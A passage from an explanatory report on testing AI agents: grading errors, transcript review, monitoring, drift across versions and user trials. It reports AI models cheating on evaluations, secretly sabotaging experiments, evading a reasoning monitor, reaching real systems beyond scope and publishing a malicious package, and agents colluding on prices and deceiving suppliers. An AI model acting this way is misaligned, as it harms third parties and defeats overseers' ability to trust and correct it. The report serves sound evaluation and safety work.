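CSET's proposal to test whole systems suits agents better, since a model that passes on its own may still fail when a search engine or another service supplies some of its input. CSET also recommends repeating tests regularly, releasing systems to small groups of users and being more open about how companies test. It accepts that companies have reasons to keep some details private, to protect their business and avoid helping attackers. The phone company can publish the conditions and results of its test without publishing the attacks. It can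 report that three people controlled one offer page and had five days and 2,000 runs. They failed to redirect a payment in the version released in December, though they had succeeded in 35% of attempts with the safeguards off.

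## Checking what a test result means

By this point the phone company has a success rate, a count of early cancellations and a rate for hijacked payments. Any of these can be wrong if the grader made mistakes or the assistant cheated. A figure can also be correct for the test but misleading about how the assistant behaves with customers, if the assistant recognised the test and acted differently. Testers can find many of these problems by reading transcripts, but they need further experiments to find some of them.

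### Runs that passed or failed for the wrong reason

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs:

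| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting a cheating run as a failure or a success requires an assumption about whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Discarding these runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement. For the phone company, counting cheating runs as failures makes the most sense, because an assistant that games the test has not shown that it can serve a customer. The company should still report how many runs this rule affected.

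Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers implemented it. An agent may look up the answer, for instance in an online walkthrough of a hacking exercise (solution contamination), or satisfy the automatic scoring without doing the task (grader gaming). They searched CAISI's old transcripts and found that agents had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and at least 4.8% of runs on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

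Models try to cheat more often than they succeed. According to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of AISI's cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between capability and attempts to cheat, so testers cannot assume that a stronger model needs more or less checking.

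Other errors make an agent look worse than it is. Suppose the phone assistant passes 2,760 of 3,000 switches, or 92%, and the testers read 100 passes and 100 failures chosen at random. In three of the passes, the assistant had found the grader's answer file. In ten of the failures, a copied website was broken, and in another ten the grader rejected a valid switch. If the testers apply these shares to all the runs and leave out the broken tasks, the corrected success rate is about 90.8%.

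That correction is small but uncertain, because three bad passes in 100 are compatible with a true share from 0.6% to 8.5%, or 17 to 235 of the 2,760 passes. Grading errors matter even more for rare failures. If the grader catches only 80% of early cancellations, 3,000 clean runs are no longer enough to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the company needs about 3,750. The company can estimate the grader's detection rate by having it grade transcripts with planted early cancellations.

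Once testers find a loophole, they should close it and repeat the affected runs. Hamin and Edelman also recommend stating clear rules in the task prompt, since one agent may treat a web search as ordinary research and another as forbidden.

### More transcripts than anyone can read

AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* says that the institute's tests generate thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages. Anthropic had far more to search when it looked for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during tests. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The AI agent it relied on for this search left out a set of transcripts from tests in which Claude also turned out to have access. One of these contained the January incident, so reviewing the 141,000 could not have revealed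 it. The incident surfaced only while the company was collecting transcripts for METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. Reading those 9.2 million at ten minutes each would take one person working full time more than 800 years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

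Finding all four known incidents is a useful but weak check on the search. At 95% confidence, it rules out only detection rates below about 47%. The company also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search, and unfamiliar ones might be harder to spot.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a smaller search that testers can build. Three language models each receive the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. Each model identifies any cheating, points to the relevant messages and gives a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted cases with an average confidence of at least 5. A lower limit would catch more cheating but give people more false alarms to read.

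A single long run can also be too much to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from AISI that places a whole run on one timeline and numbers each output of the main agent as a turn. The tool extracts recorded facts, such as token use, messages from the human operator, and the start of each sub-agent (another agent that does part of the work). It also uses a language model to label what the agent was doing, using categories that the evaluators define beforehand. A reviewer can trace each label back to the passage it describes.

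The researchers tried Transect on a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a machine-learning paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in sub-agents. Only 2 of the main agent's 580 outputs were labeled as forming hypotheses, while writing and reviewing the manuscript used about three quarters of the tokens. In the finished paper, 18 of 46 references had no match in three publication registries, compared with 4 of 69 in an unpublished human-written paper on the same problem. A missing match doesn't prove that the agent invented a reference, but reviewers can use it to choose which references to check.

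Opus 4.7 also labelled each output five times, and chose the same research category all five times for 81.7% of outputs. As Pilditch and colleagues point out, this agreement does not show that the labels are correct. A judge that always mistakes planning for writing would give the same wrong label every time. The judge also gave each output only one main label, so it may have missed hypotheses that the agent formed while doing something else. To check for these errors, people would have to label a sample of outputs without seeing the judge's labels.

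### Why the agent did it

Testers often need to know why an agent failed as well as how often. They can read the agent's written reasoning or stop a run and ask it, but neither method is fully reliable. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently admit to the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Often the models' reasoning did not mention the cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

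In its July account of its incidents, Anthropic largely accepted the models' written statements that they believed they were in a simulation. Before revising the account in September, the company tested this by showing separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 each tool result from that model's incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said the system was real in about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, but it interpreted it differently in the middle of its task.

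Anthropic also reran parts of the incidents with the evidence altered:

1. The researchers choose a point in the transcript shortly before the action they want to explain.
2. They change something the agent has just seen, such as a website's security certificate, or add a message.
3. The model continues from that point many times. If it continues for several turns, another model imitates the tools.
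4. A grader counts how often the model takes the action, and the researchers compare this with reruns of the original transcript.

If a belief caused the action, evidence that changes the belief should also change how often the model acts.

| Model | What the researchers changed | Reruns in which the model went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to decide on publishing its malicious package | Nothing | About 45% |
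| | Added signs of a real system | About 45% |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | Nothing | 69% |
| | Added a record showing an established business | 67% |
| | Added a banner saying that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all only reading |
| | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

With the added signs, the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead just as often. Its stated belief in a simulation therefore can't fully explain what it did. Only an unambiguous line saying that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

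Opus 4.7 had openly described the company as real, and its behaviour depended on whether it seemed to have permission, so a clear statement of scope might have prevented its attack. This would have been less reliable for Mythos 5. A reminder of the scope stopped it in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

Reruns have their own weaknesses. An edited transcript may contain contradictions that make the model suspicious, and the model may continue misbehaving partly because its earlier misbehaviour is still in the transcript. Anthropic used language models to grade the reruns and trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. Its researchers still put most trust in written reasoning and answers to questions, because they have the most experience interpreting them. I think their own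 results give a reason to check such answers, since Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of cases when told that its answer was private, and in 13% otherwise.

The phone company can use the same method. Suppose the assistant cancels a contract early and explains that it thought the new provider had confirmed the order. The testers rerun the test from just before the cancellation, 50 times with each of three versions of the provider's e-mail, in which the order is confirmed, received or rejected. If the assistant cancels in about 60% of the reruns with every version, its explanation is wrong, and rewording the confirmation e-mail won't prevent early cancellations.

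Mythos 5 misled Anthropic's monitor of written reasoning, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the incident. When Anthropic gave the monitor only the actions and tool results, without the model's reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But in the incident with the internal research model, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had described it in its reasoning. Testers should therefore run a monitor both with and without the reasoning, and review a run if either version flags it.

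Anthropic also tried the classifier that blocks risky actions in its coding product. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise. The company says its newer live monitors, built to catch sandbox escapes, reliably catch all of this behaviour. It built them after the incidents, so a fairer test would use incidents the designers had not seen.

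### Does the agent know it is in a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. Testers usually measure it by counting the runs in which the model writes this in its reasoning. They can also ask the model whether it is being tested, or make the environment more realistic and see whether its behaviour changes.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) counted how often models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. In a simulated AI laboratory, the agent had to run an experiment it had earlier objected to, and the researchers checked for secret sabotage. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of 20 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 5 of 20, while no model from another company did so in more than 2 of 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned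 a test and 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. With so few runs, that difference is almost no evidence about whether suspicion affected its behaviour.

A low count is also weak evidence that a model is unaware of being tested. Twenty runs without a mention of testing are compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, and a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Anthropic looked for unwritten beliefs with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the translation suggested that the environment was real. The translations can contain made-up content, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

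A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would with customers, which makes the result too reassuring. It may also behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. To find out which is happening, it is better to run the same task in a crude copy of the real environment and a convincing one than to compare runs where the model does and doesn't state a suspicion. Those runs may differ for another reason, since the scenarios that look most artificial may also be the most tempting.

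### Two readings of Anthropic's replication

Anthropic recreated the conditions of the incidents in a simulated hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. An AI auditor ran the simulation and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or publishing a malicious package, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

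The two newer models took these actions only when they had said that the environment was simulated. Similarly, Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, an agent in AISI's July incident had likewise thought GitHub was probably real but treated the developers there as part of the test.

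The results for the newer models can be read as reassuring. The models were right that they were in a simulation, and nobody was harmed. A language model wrote the auditor's messages from supposed humans, which may have given the simulation away. The newer models also concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and when they did conclude this, they acted harmfully less often than Mythos 5 did. On this reading, the 31% and 33% figures mostly reflect how unconvincing the simulation was.

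It is worrying that Mythos 5 wrote the same thing on the real internet, where it was wrong. If a model acts harmfully whenever it believes that nothing is real, people are safe only as long as that belief is accurate. Anthropic suggests that training in simulated environments may bias its models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. A model may also adopt the belief because it would justify what the model does next.

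The replication can't show which reading is right, because the belief was true in every run. Replays of the original incidents help somewhat, because the evidence in those incidents came from the real internet. At the point where Mythos 5 had decided to publish its package, Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay and Mythos 5.1 declined in about 85%. But at the point where the research model began attacking its neighbours, Opus 5 almost always went ahead, while Mythos 5.1 declined about 75% of the time. These replays lasted one turn and started from another model's actions, so they are only a rough guide. They support the reassuring reading more strongly for Mythos 5.1 than for Opus 5, but don't fully support it for either model.

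A better experiment would keep the exercise the same and gradually make the simulation more convincing. If the models then mention a simulation less often and harmful actions also become less common, the models are probably responding to real clues. If they keep mentioning a simulation at the same rate, the belief is more a habit than an inference, and the worrying interpretation becomes much more likely.

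Changing the scenario also changed which models looked worst. In simulated coding tasks that were impossible to finish without crossing a sandbox boundary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. In the hacking exercise, Sonnet 4.6 acted harmfully in only 27% of runs. A company choosing a model should therefore look at the scenario closest to its own use.

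### Comparing tests with use

Some failures appear only when people start using an agent for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this happening with the model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

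*OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions* reports that the new safeguards caught significantly more misaligned actions when OpenAI repeated the failure scenarios. The actions they missed were minor, such as starting unnecessary coding sessions with elevated permissions. As with repeating old attacks in red-teaming, this result shows that the safeguards work on known failures but is weaker evidence that they will catch new ones.

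The phone company can check its sandbox against past use before it trusts the results for a new version. Suppose the previous version cancelled early in 60 of 20,000 real switches. The testers remove the customers' personal details, rebuild those 60 cases in the sandbox up to the moment before the cancellation, and run the old version ten times on each. It won't fail every time, because chance played a part in the original failures. But if it cancels early in only 3 of the 600 runs, the sandbox probably lacks something that contributed to the real failures, such as the provider's confusing wording. If it cancels early in 200, the testers can reasonably use the same cases to compare the new version. They should also add several hundred cases that went well, since the new version may fail where the old one didn't.

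Testers can also measure misbehaviour directly in records of ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* uses 8,600 transcripts from a public dataset of real coding sessions. This avoids evaluation awareness because the sessions were not tests. However, the method can't assess a version of an agent that nobody has used yet, and a failure has already affected someone by the time it appears in the data.

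Anthropic says that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the incidents. It had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and could not be solved within its scope. The audits did contain a faint signal, in a comparison of two versions of Mythos 5. One version had been trained with extra exercises that taught it to accept failure and respect boundaries. The other scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. A difference within the usual variation may still be real, since the test may have been too small to detect it.

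The company has since added the recreated incidents to its standard tests, and it plans to test runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and groups of agents. AISI has also built simulations of this kind, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in them more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These tests cover failures that have already happened. To find out whether they also predict other failures, evaluators could build tests from half of the known incidents and check whether the models that fail them are the ones involved in the other half. The phone company could do the same with customer complaints from different months.

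Better results on these tests will also be harder to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. If a future model misbehaves much less in tests, it may be better aligned, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks traditional pre-release tests cannot distinguish the two, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

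## Following an agent through weeks of use and changes of version

Even a trustworthy test result describes one version of an agent at one time. Suppose the phone company's assistant failed in 2% of switches when it was released in March, but fails in 4% in September. Such a change in an agent's behaviour or results, whether gradual or sudden, is called drift. The company needs to know whether the agent or the world around it has changed, because going back to the March version won't help if the providers have redesigned their websites.

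### Why an agent that passed in March may fail in September

The most obvious cause of a drop in an agent's performance is a new model, since a newer model is not better at every job. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on the money it has at the end. Andon Labs (2026) reports in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 over six runs, less than the $11,182 of its predecessor, Opus 5. The leaderboard in *Vending-Bench 2* (Andon Labs) gives a margin of $2,094 either way for Opus 5's average, so the drop could be chance. Still, a company using Opus 5 for similar work would have no reason to assume that the update would help.

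Results can also change when the model's name stays the same. According to Aigazine, Kimi K2 Thinking ended a Vending-Bench run with more money when Andon Labs ran it through the developer's own service than through another company's.

Changes to the harness or a tool can be just as harmful and much harder to notice. A provider's ordering system might start returning "accepted" instead of "pending". If the assistant takes this as confirmation, it will cancel old contracts too early, even though nobody at the phone company has changed anything.

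An agent's memory causes trouble as it fills. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so the harness has to drop or condense older material. Mona, an Andon Labs agent that uses Google's Gemini, runs a café in Stockholm. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) quotes an Andon Labs employee who suspected the context window was the cause, because Mona forgets an order once the record of it drops out. Luna, the agent that manages Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, wrote an attendance policy and later lost track of it (HRKatha, 2026). *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but somebody first had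 to remind it of its rules. The phone assistant could have the opposite problem and rely on outdated notes.

Users also find new uses for the assistant. The owner of a small firm may ask it to switch 30 phones at once, a request that no test scenario covered.

Finally, other agents adapt. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books reservations. It passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, dozens of agents from many providers are competing for scarce slots, faster responses are expected, and the other agents have changed their strategies. The booking agent's own arrival helped change the market, so its test would have become outdated even if nothing else had changed.

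### Three ways to follow an agent

In a continuous run, the agent works for weeks or months with its memory intact, either in a sandbox or in real use. Testers can see how one event leads to another, such as a careless note in week 2 that causes a wrong order in week 20. The cause of a general decline is harder to find because the memory, the users and the surroundings all change together. Saved snapshots help with this. For example, testers in September could start one copy of the agent with its current memory and another with its memory from March, then give both the same tasks. If the copy with the September memory fails more often, what the agent has stored since March is the likely cause.

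The second design is a repeated test battery, a set of tasks that testers run at regular intervals and at every update. If the tasks, the sandbox, the simulated customers and the grader stay the same, any change in the results beyond chance must come from the agent. Running the battery on a schedule, even when nobody has updated anything, can reveal unannounced changes by the model provider. But an unchanged battery keeps testing the agent under the conditions that held when the battery was built, even after the conditions of real use have changed.

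Reid and colleagues suggest two remedies for outdated tests. One is to measure the agent against an internal baseline, which shows whether its behaviour has drifted regardless of what has happened around it. The other is to update the sandbox regularly to match current conditions. Each covers a weakness of the other. Suppose the booking agent's developers keep their March sandbox, which has five rival agents, and build a new one in September with 40. They run both versions of the agent in both and count how often it gets the customer a slot:

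| | March sandbox | September sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| March version | 90% | 62% |
| September version | 89% | 70% |

The market has become much harder, and the new version performs better in it than the old one would have. Developers who kept only the March sandbox would see 89% and think the agent was still working well. If they had only the September version's result in the September sandbox, they would compare 70% with March's 90% and might wrongly blame the update for the drop.

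The third design is to grade a sample of records from live use, which includes requests that no tester would have invented. Sampling is necessary because agents produce too much to read in full. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

The sample should include some records that look harmless. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 switches in a month and a program flags 400 as suspicious. Reviewers read all 400 and find 120 failures. They also read a random 500 of the other 9,600 and find five, which suggests about 96 failures among the unflagged records. The estimated failure rate is about 2.2%, compared with 1.2% from the flagged records alone. The estimate is still rough, because five failures in 500 are compatible with about 30 to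 220 failures among the 9,600.

Live records are the weakest of the three designs for telling a change in the agent from a change in the world. Suppose the assistant fails in 1% of ordinary switches and 10% of family plans. If the share of family plans grows from 11% to 33%, the overall failure rate rises from 2% to 4% even though the agent hasn't changed. Comparing failure rates within each kind of request reveals this, because those rates stay the same. When the company brings in a new version, it can also keep the old one running for a few weeks and assign customers to the two at random. Both versions then face the same websites and similar customers, so a difference in failure rates larger than chance would explain comes from the version.

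### What long runs have found so far

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*). The shop lost money. Weeks with losses became rare in the following months, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). During that time, Anthropic moved the shop to Sonnet 4.0 and then to Sonnet 4.5. It also showed the agent what its stock had cost, gave it a web browser, and required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive and new machines in New York and London. Because Anthropic made all these changes while the trial was running, we can't tell from it how much each one helped.

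The chief executive's record shows how misleading a single measure can be. After it arrived, the shop gave about 80% fewer discounts, but three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money despite this agent.

The customers had also changed. Staff had spent months trying to trick the shopkeeper into bad deals, and many grew tired of it, which may explain part of the improvement. Anthropic then handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*. According to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. A fall in failures during a long run is therefore weak evidence that the agent has become more robust, unless people keep attacking it at the same rate.

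By then, Andon Labs had turned such trials into regular monitoring. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines, six models and more than 500 users. The company examined both the agents' performance and misbehaviour such as deceiving customers.

Its 2026 trials gave agents whole businesses to run. Mona's café opened in mid-April with a budget of $21,000, and by May 12 it had spent more than $16,000 and taken $5,700 in sales. In November it was still unprofitable, with fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. On many days, model usage alone cost at least as much as the café took in. Luna's shop also opened in April, according to Barmann (2026) in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*. In September, a visiting reporter found it losing money fast,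 with no customers. Each trial was a single run with no human-managed shop for comparison, and new cafés often lose money, so the trials are better evidence about particular faults, such as forgotten orders, than about whether agents can run a business.

*Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs' newest test, has agents invent their own businesses and compete for profit in the real world. Sales were few in early figures from December 2026. One business, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177, and another, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two and lost $503.

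Agents make more money running simulated businesses. GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench 2 in September with an average of $15,515 from a starting balance of $500. Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn $63,000, about four times as much, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

In Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and began to coordinate prices by e-mail. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. In September, Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude, but all three deceived their suppliers. For example, Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. A test that checked only for price agreements would have recorded an improvement and missed the deception.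 The models faced different competitors in the two tests, so the model updates may not explain why the collusion stopped.

The longest of these runs is the AI Village, where the organisation Sage has kept frontier agents working in a shared environment with persistent memory for over a year. Reid and colleagues report that the agents built a public page where outside agents can contact them, revised its conventions when exchanges went badly, and added themselves to agent registries. After a year, the agents had built part of their own environment, and a test written at the start could not have included that part.

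### How many runs it takes to notice drift

Suppose the failure rate rises from *p₁* to *p₂*, and the testers want an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. The number of independent runs they need in each period is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)².

For a rise from 2% to 4%, the expression in square brackets is 0.058 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so *n* is about 1,140. With 300 runs in each period, the chance of detecting the same rise is only about 30%, and a team that saw no significant difference could easily conclude that its agent was stable.

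In a sandbox, 1,140 runs cost $456 at $0.40 of model usage each, and 50 parallel copies finish them in about four hours. Giving both versions the same scenarios reduces the number of runs needed to about 600 if the two versions' results have a correlation of 0.5.

Live use is slower. At 100 switches a day, the company needs more than eleven days to collect 1,140, and by then the higher failure rate has affected about 23 extra customers. Grading the records by hand, at ten minutes each, would take 190 hours.

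An agent that changes every three weeks may not stay the same long enough for the company to detect the rise. At 100 switches a day, each version handles about 2,100, and the company can detect the rise halfway through the three weeks. At 20 a day, it would need 57 days and would have updated the agent twice by then. A small company therefore has to rely on its sandbox to judge each update, and can use live records mainly to find new kinds of failure.

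Small declines in reliability are harder to catch. Suppose the failure rate rises from 2% to 4% over six updates, each adding a third of a percentage point. A test with 1,140 runs of each version has only about an 8% chance of detecting the first increase, and the company would need about 30,000 runs of each version for an 80% chance. Every update could pass a comparison with its predecessor while the failure rate doubled. The company should also compare each new version with a fixed reference, such as the March release. If it already has 3,000 runs of that release on the same test, it needs about 860 runs of a new version for an 80% chance of detecting the full rise.

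Frequent testing also produces false alarms. With an update every three weeks, the company makes about 17 comparisons a year. Even if the agent's performance never changes, there is about a 35% chance that at least one comparison will suggest a significant decline, assuming the comparisons are independent. Repeating the test with new scenarios before acting on a worrying result removes most of these false alarms.

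For live monitoring, the company can set an alarm threshold in advance. If a program can grade all 700 switches in a week and the normal failure rate is known to be 2%, an alarm set at 24 failures goes off in just under 1% of normal weeks, or roughly once every two years. If the failure rate rises to 4%, the alarm goes off in about 80% of weeks. This method needs fewer cases than comparing two periods because it treats the normal rate as known, so the company needs a good estimate of that rate first.

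### What gets in the way

Providers may withdraw an old version before the study ends. *Gemini 3.1 Pro + Antigravity*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a programmer's forced move from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro on March 9. The new version scored 77.1% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, up from 31.1%, but the programmer found it worse for daily work. This is only one person's experience. Testers should ask for the retirement date before they start and run the old version on a large set of tasks while they can. They can also run a model with downloadable weights through every test battery, since no provider can withdraw their copy. If this model's failure rate rises from 10% to 14%, the sandbox or the grader has changed.

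Live records contain private data, such as addresses, bank details and the reasons for a move. The company can remove this data before reviewers see the records, but that may also remove the cause of a failure, such as an unusual address the assistant misread. It can review only the records of customers who agree, but those customers may differ from the ones who don't. Deleting the records after a month protects customers but prevents the company from running an improved grader on them later. The company can recreate important failures with invented customers to preserve the cases without the personal data.

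Changes in the rate of a rare failure take far more runs to detect. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 runs in each period. Testing the agent in the conditions where the failure occurs, such as late confirmations, is usually the only practical way to monitor it.

Long runs cost a lot and provide few independent results. A year at one café is a single run, however many sales it includes. A simulated clock makes repetition possible, and Andon Labs runs each model through its simulated year five or six times. Testers can also start 50 copies from a snapshot of week 20 instead of repeating the first 19 weeks. This gives a good estimate of what an agent with that history does next, but it is weak evidence about agents with other histories.

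Test sets also leak. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled from the published paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions. It also ordered in quantities too small to get wholesale prices, and finished 12th. The model's suspicion may have lowered its score, although the usual worry is that a leak will raise scores. In either case, the result is a poor guide to how the model would run a real vending machine. Testers can keep some tasks secret and add new ones each quarter. If a new version improves by eight points on the old tasks but by only one on new tasks of the same difficulty, a leak is a likely explanation.

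### Version logs, release gates and triggers

A version log continues the record that the planner made before the first test, with a dated entry for every later change. Each entry should name the model version and the company that serves the model. The log should also cover changes to the sandbox, the simulated customer and the grader, since these changes can be mistaken for drift. Every transcript should include the number of the log entry in effect when the test was run, so that reviewers can group failures by version.

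The log has to come from the harness and the engineers, because an agent can't reliably report how it is set up. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna named Claude as its model but could not tell whether it was running in the cloud or on Andon Labs' premises.

A release gate is a set of conditions that a new version must meet before customers get it. For the phone assistant, the company could use four:

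1. The new version passes every task based on a past failure that the company has repaired.
2. It stays below the fixed limit for early cancellations.
3. It does no worse than either the current version or the March release, by more than a margin set in advance.
4. It then serves 5% of customers for a week without setting off the live alarm, while the old version remains ready to take over.

At 100 switches a day, the last condition covers only 35 switches, which is enough to detect a serious fault but not a rise from 2% to 4%. A smaller company would need to include a larger share of its customers or run a longer trial.

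Some changes call for a new test even when the company has not planned a release:

| Trigger | What to run |
|---|---|
| New model, or a new company serving the same model | The whole battery, including attacks, with the old version alongside |
| New prompt, tool or permission | Every task that depends on it, and a random sample of the rest |
| Redesigned website or reworded confirmation | The current version on both the old copy and an updated one |
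| Memory larger or older than in any earlier test | The battery, starting from a snapshot with a memory of that size |
| A new kind of request passes 2% of live use | New scenarios for that request |
| Live alarm, or one severe failure | The failed cases, rebuilt in the sandbox, after going back to the old version if possible |
| Three months without a full test | The whole battery, in an updated sandbox |

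The last row matters because the other triggers depend on somebody noticing a change. Anthropic also combines the two kinds of timing. It reports on each new model at its release and produces risk reports every three to six months.

An urgent security repair can't always wait for 1,140 runs. The company can release it after running the tasks based on past failures and run the rest of the battery the same day, as long as somebody has the authority to withdraw the repair if the results are bad.

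## Following the people who use agents: randomised trials

The tests described so far measure the agent. Researchers have to study its users to find out whether they rely on it too much, lose skills, change their views or get more done.

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, argue that most safety tests miss harms that build up through repeated use. Those tests grade single replies, treat all users as alike, and measure what a system can do rather than how it affects people. For example, a grader can find manipulative language in a message without learning whether it changed anyone's decision. They recommend measuring what people think and feel, what they do, and the quality of what they produce with the system. For the phone assistant, that could mean measuring how much customers trust it, whether they open a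 contract before agreeing to it, and how good the contract is.

An agent can improve some of these measures while worsening others. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with either a coding agent, which edited their files, or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). Users still preferred agents. The experiment took one session, so although it shows that the students understood that code less well, it doesn't show that they lost any skill.

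### A trial of the phone assistant

Suppose the phone company wants to know whether a year with the assistant makes customers worse at noticing bad contract terms. It first has to choose a control group. If that group uses an ordinary comparison website, the trial measures the whole effect of having the assistant. The trial would instead measure the effect of handing over the last steps if the control group had an assistant that finds offers but can't order them. The company chooses the website. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run trials of how AI affects human performance. The control groups in those trials ranged from people with basic internet search to people with access to human experts, so the size of an effect means little unless the report identifies the control group.

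Most people change phone contracts only every year or two, so the company recruits people who manage several phones, such as parents and owners of small firms. This gives it more contract changes per person, but the results may not hold for customers with one phone.

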